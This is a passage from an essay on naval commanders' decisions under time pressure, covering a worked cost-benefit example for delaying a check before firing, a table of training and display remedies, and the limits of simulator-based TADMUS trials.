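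*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarizes earlier work showing that hedged wording such as "it may be" makes people less likely to accept advice but doesn't make their decisions more accurate. Hedging lowers people's trust in the machine without helping them judge when they should trust it less.

### A few minutes of danger

A captain with a possible attacker ten miles away doesn't have time to hold a briefing, do a crystal-ball exercise and read an explanation from his computer. Hesitating can also get his crew killed. In *Shoot, Don't Shoot*, which describes a course for Australian Air Force intelligence staff, Maclean (2017) warns that making no decision can be riskier than making one. At sea, a delay may not reduce uncertainty, because the situation keeps changing.

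Whether a check is worth the delay depends on the odds. Suppose a captain is about to fire. A twenty-second check would reveal 60 per cent of mistaken identifications, but would give a real attacker an extra 5 per cent chance of hitting the ship. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, F the cost of shooting down a harmless aircraft and M the cost of being hit. If the check never makes him spare a real attacker, it is worthwhile when

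(1 − p) × 0.6 × F > p × 0.05 × M

If p is 88 per cent and he considers the two outcomes equally bad, the left side is 0.072 and the right side is 0.044, so he should check. If he considers a hit nine times as bad, the right side rises to about 0.4 and he should fire. If p is only 31 per cent, he should check even with that weighting. The figures are invented, but they show that the objection is sometimes correct, depending on how much a check delays him. Glancing at a line on a plot takes far less time than a discussion.

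The course designed by Marvin Cohen and colleagues also teaches officers when to stop thinking and act. They should act at once unless the risk of delay is acceptable, a mistake would have serious consequences, and the situation is unusual; all three conditions must hold. In the interviews, less experienced officers were ready to shoot as soon as they came within the official range of the enemy's weapons. More experienced officers asked from what range this enemy had actually fired before and what he would have to do before firing, such as change altitude. This often gave them more time, and they prepared their defences while they waited.

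Most of the work can be done before the danger begins. The times in the table are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Remedy | Before the danger | During it |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude history | Build the display and practise with it | A glance |
| Band of possible ranges | Build the display and practise with it | A glance, then about three minutes on a new course to shorten the band |
| Raw data | Learn to read it | Seconds for one number, much longer for a tangled sonar screen |
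| Crystal ball | Practise on many cases | Seconds if the alternatives are familiar, minutes if not |
| Staged failures | All of the training | Only the extra checks they encourage |
| Briefing | Hold it before the ship is committed | A short update at most |
| Separate judgments | Make a habit of asking before telling | Seconds |
| Machine explanation | Design one that people can check | Time to read it and check it |

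Lack of time does not excuse what happened on the Greeneville. Nobody was attacking the submarine, and taking another few minutes would only have delayed its return to port.

### From the simulator to the sea

The TADMUS trials took place in simulators, with no lives at risk, and the officers knew they were being tested. In the trials of critical thinking, the officers could not fire or turn the ship. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes plans to study the display and training together, not results from ships in service. Most of the AI experiments were even less like work on a warship, because they used puzzles or everyday questions.

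Accident rates are unlikely to fill this gap. The Vincennes and the Gettysburg shot down harmless aircraft 36 years apart. If a new display halved the risk of such errors, the Navy might wait many decades to see the difference, and its ships, crews and opponents would have changed by then.

Smaller errors happen more often and would be easier to count. A navy could record how often operators misreport an altitude, attach a report to the wrong track or fail to check a contact's range, and compare ships that have a new display or training course with ships that don't. It would need recordings of what the crew said to each other as well as the computers' data. The Vincennes investigators largely lacked such recordings.
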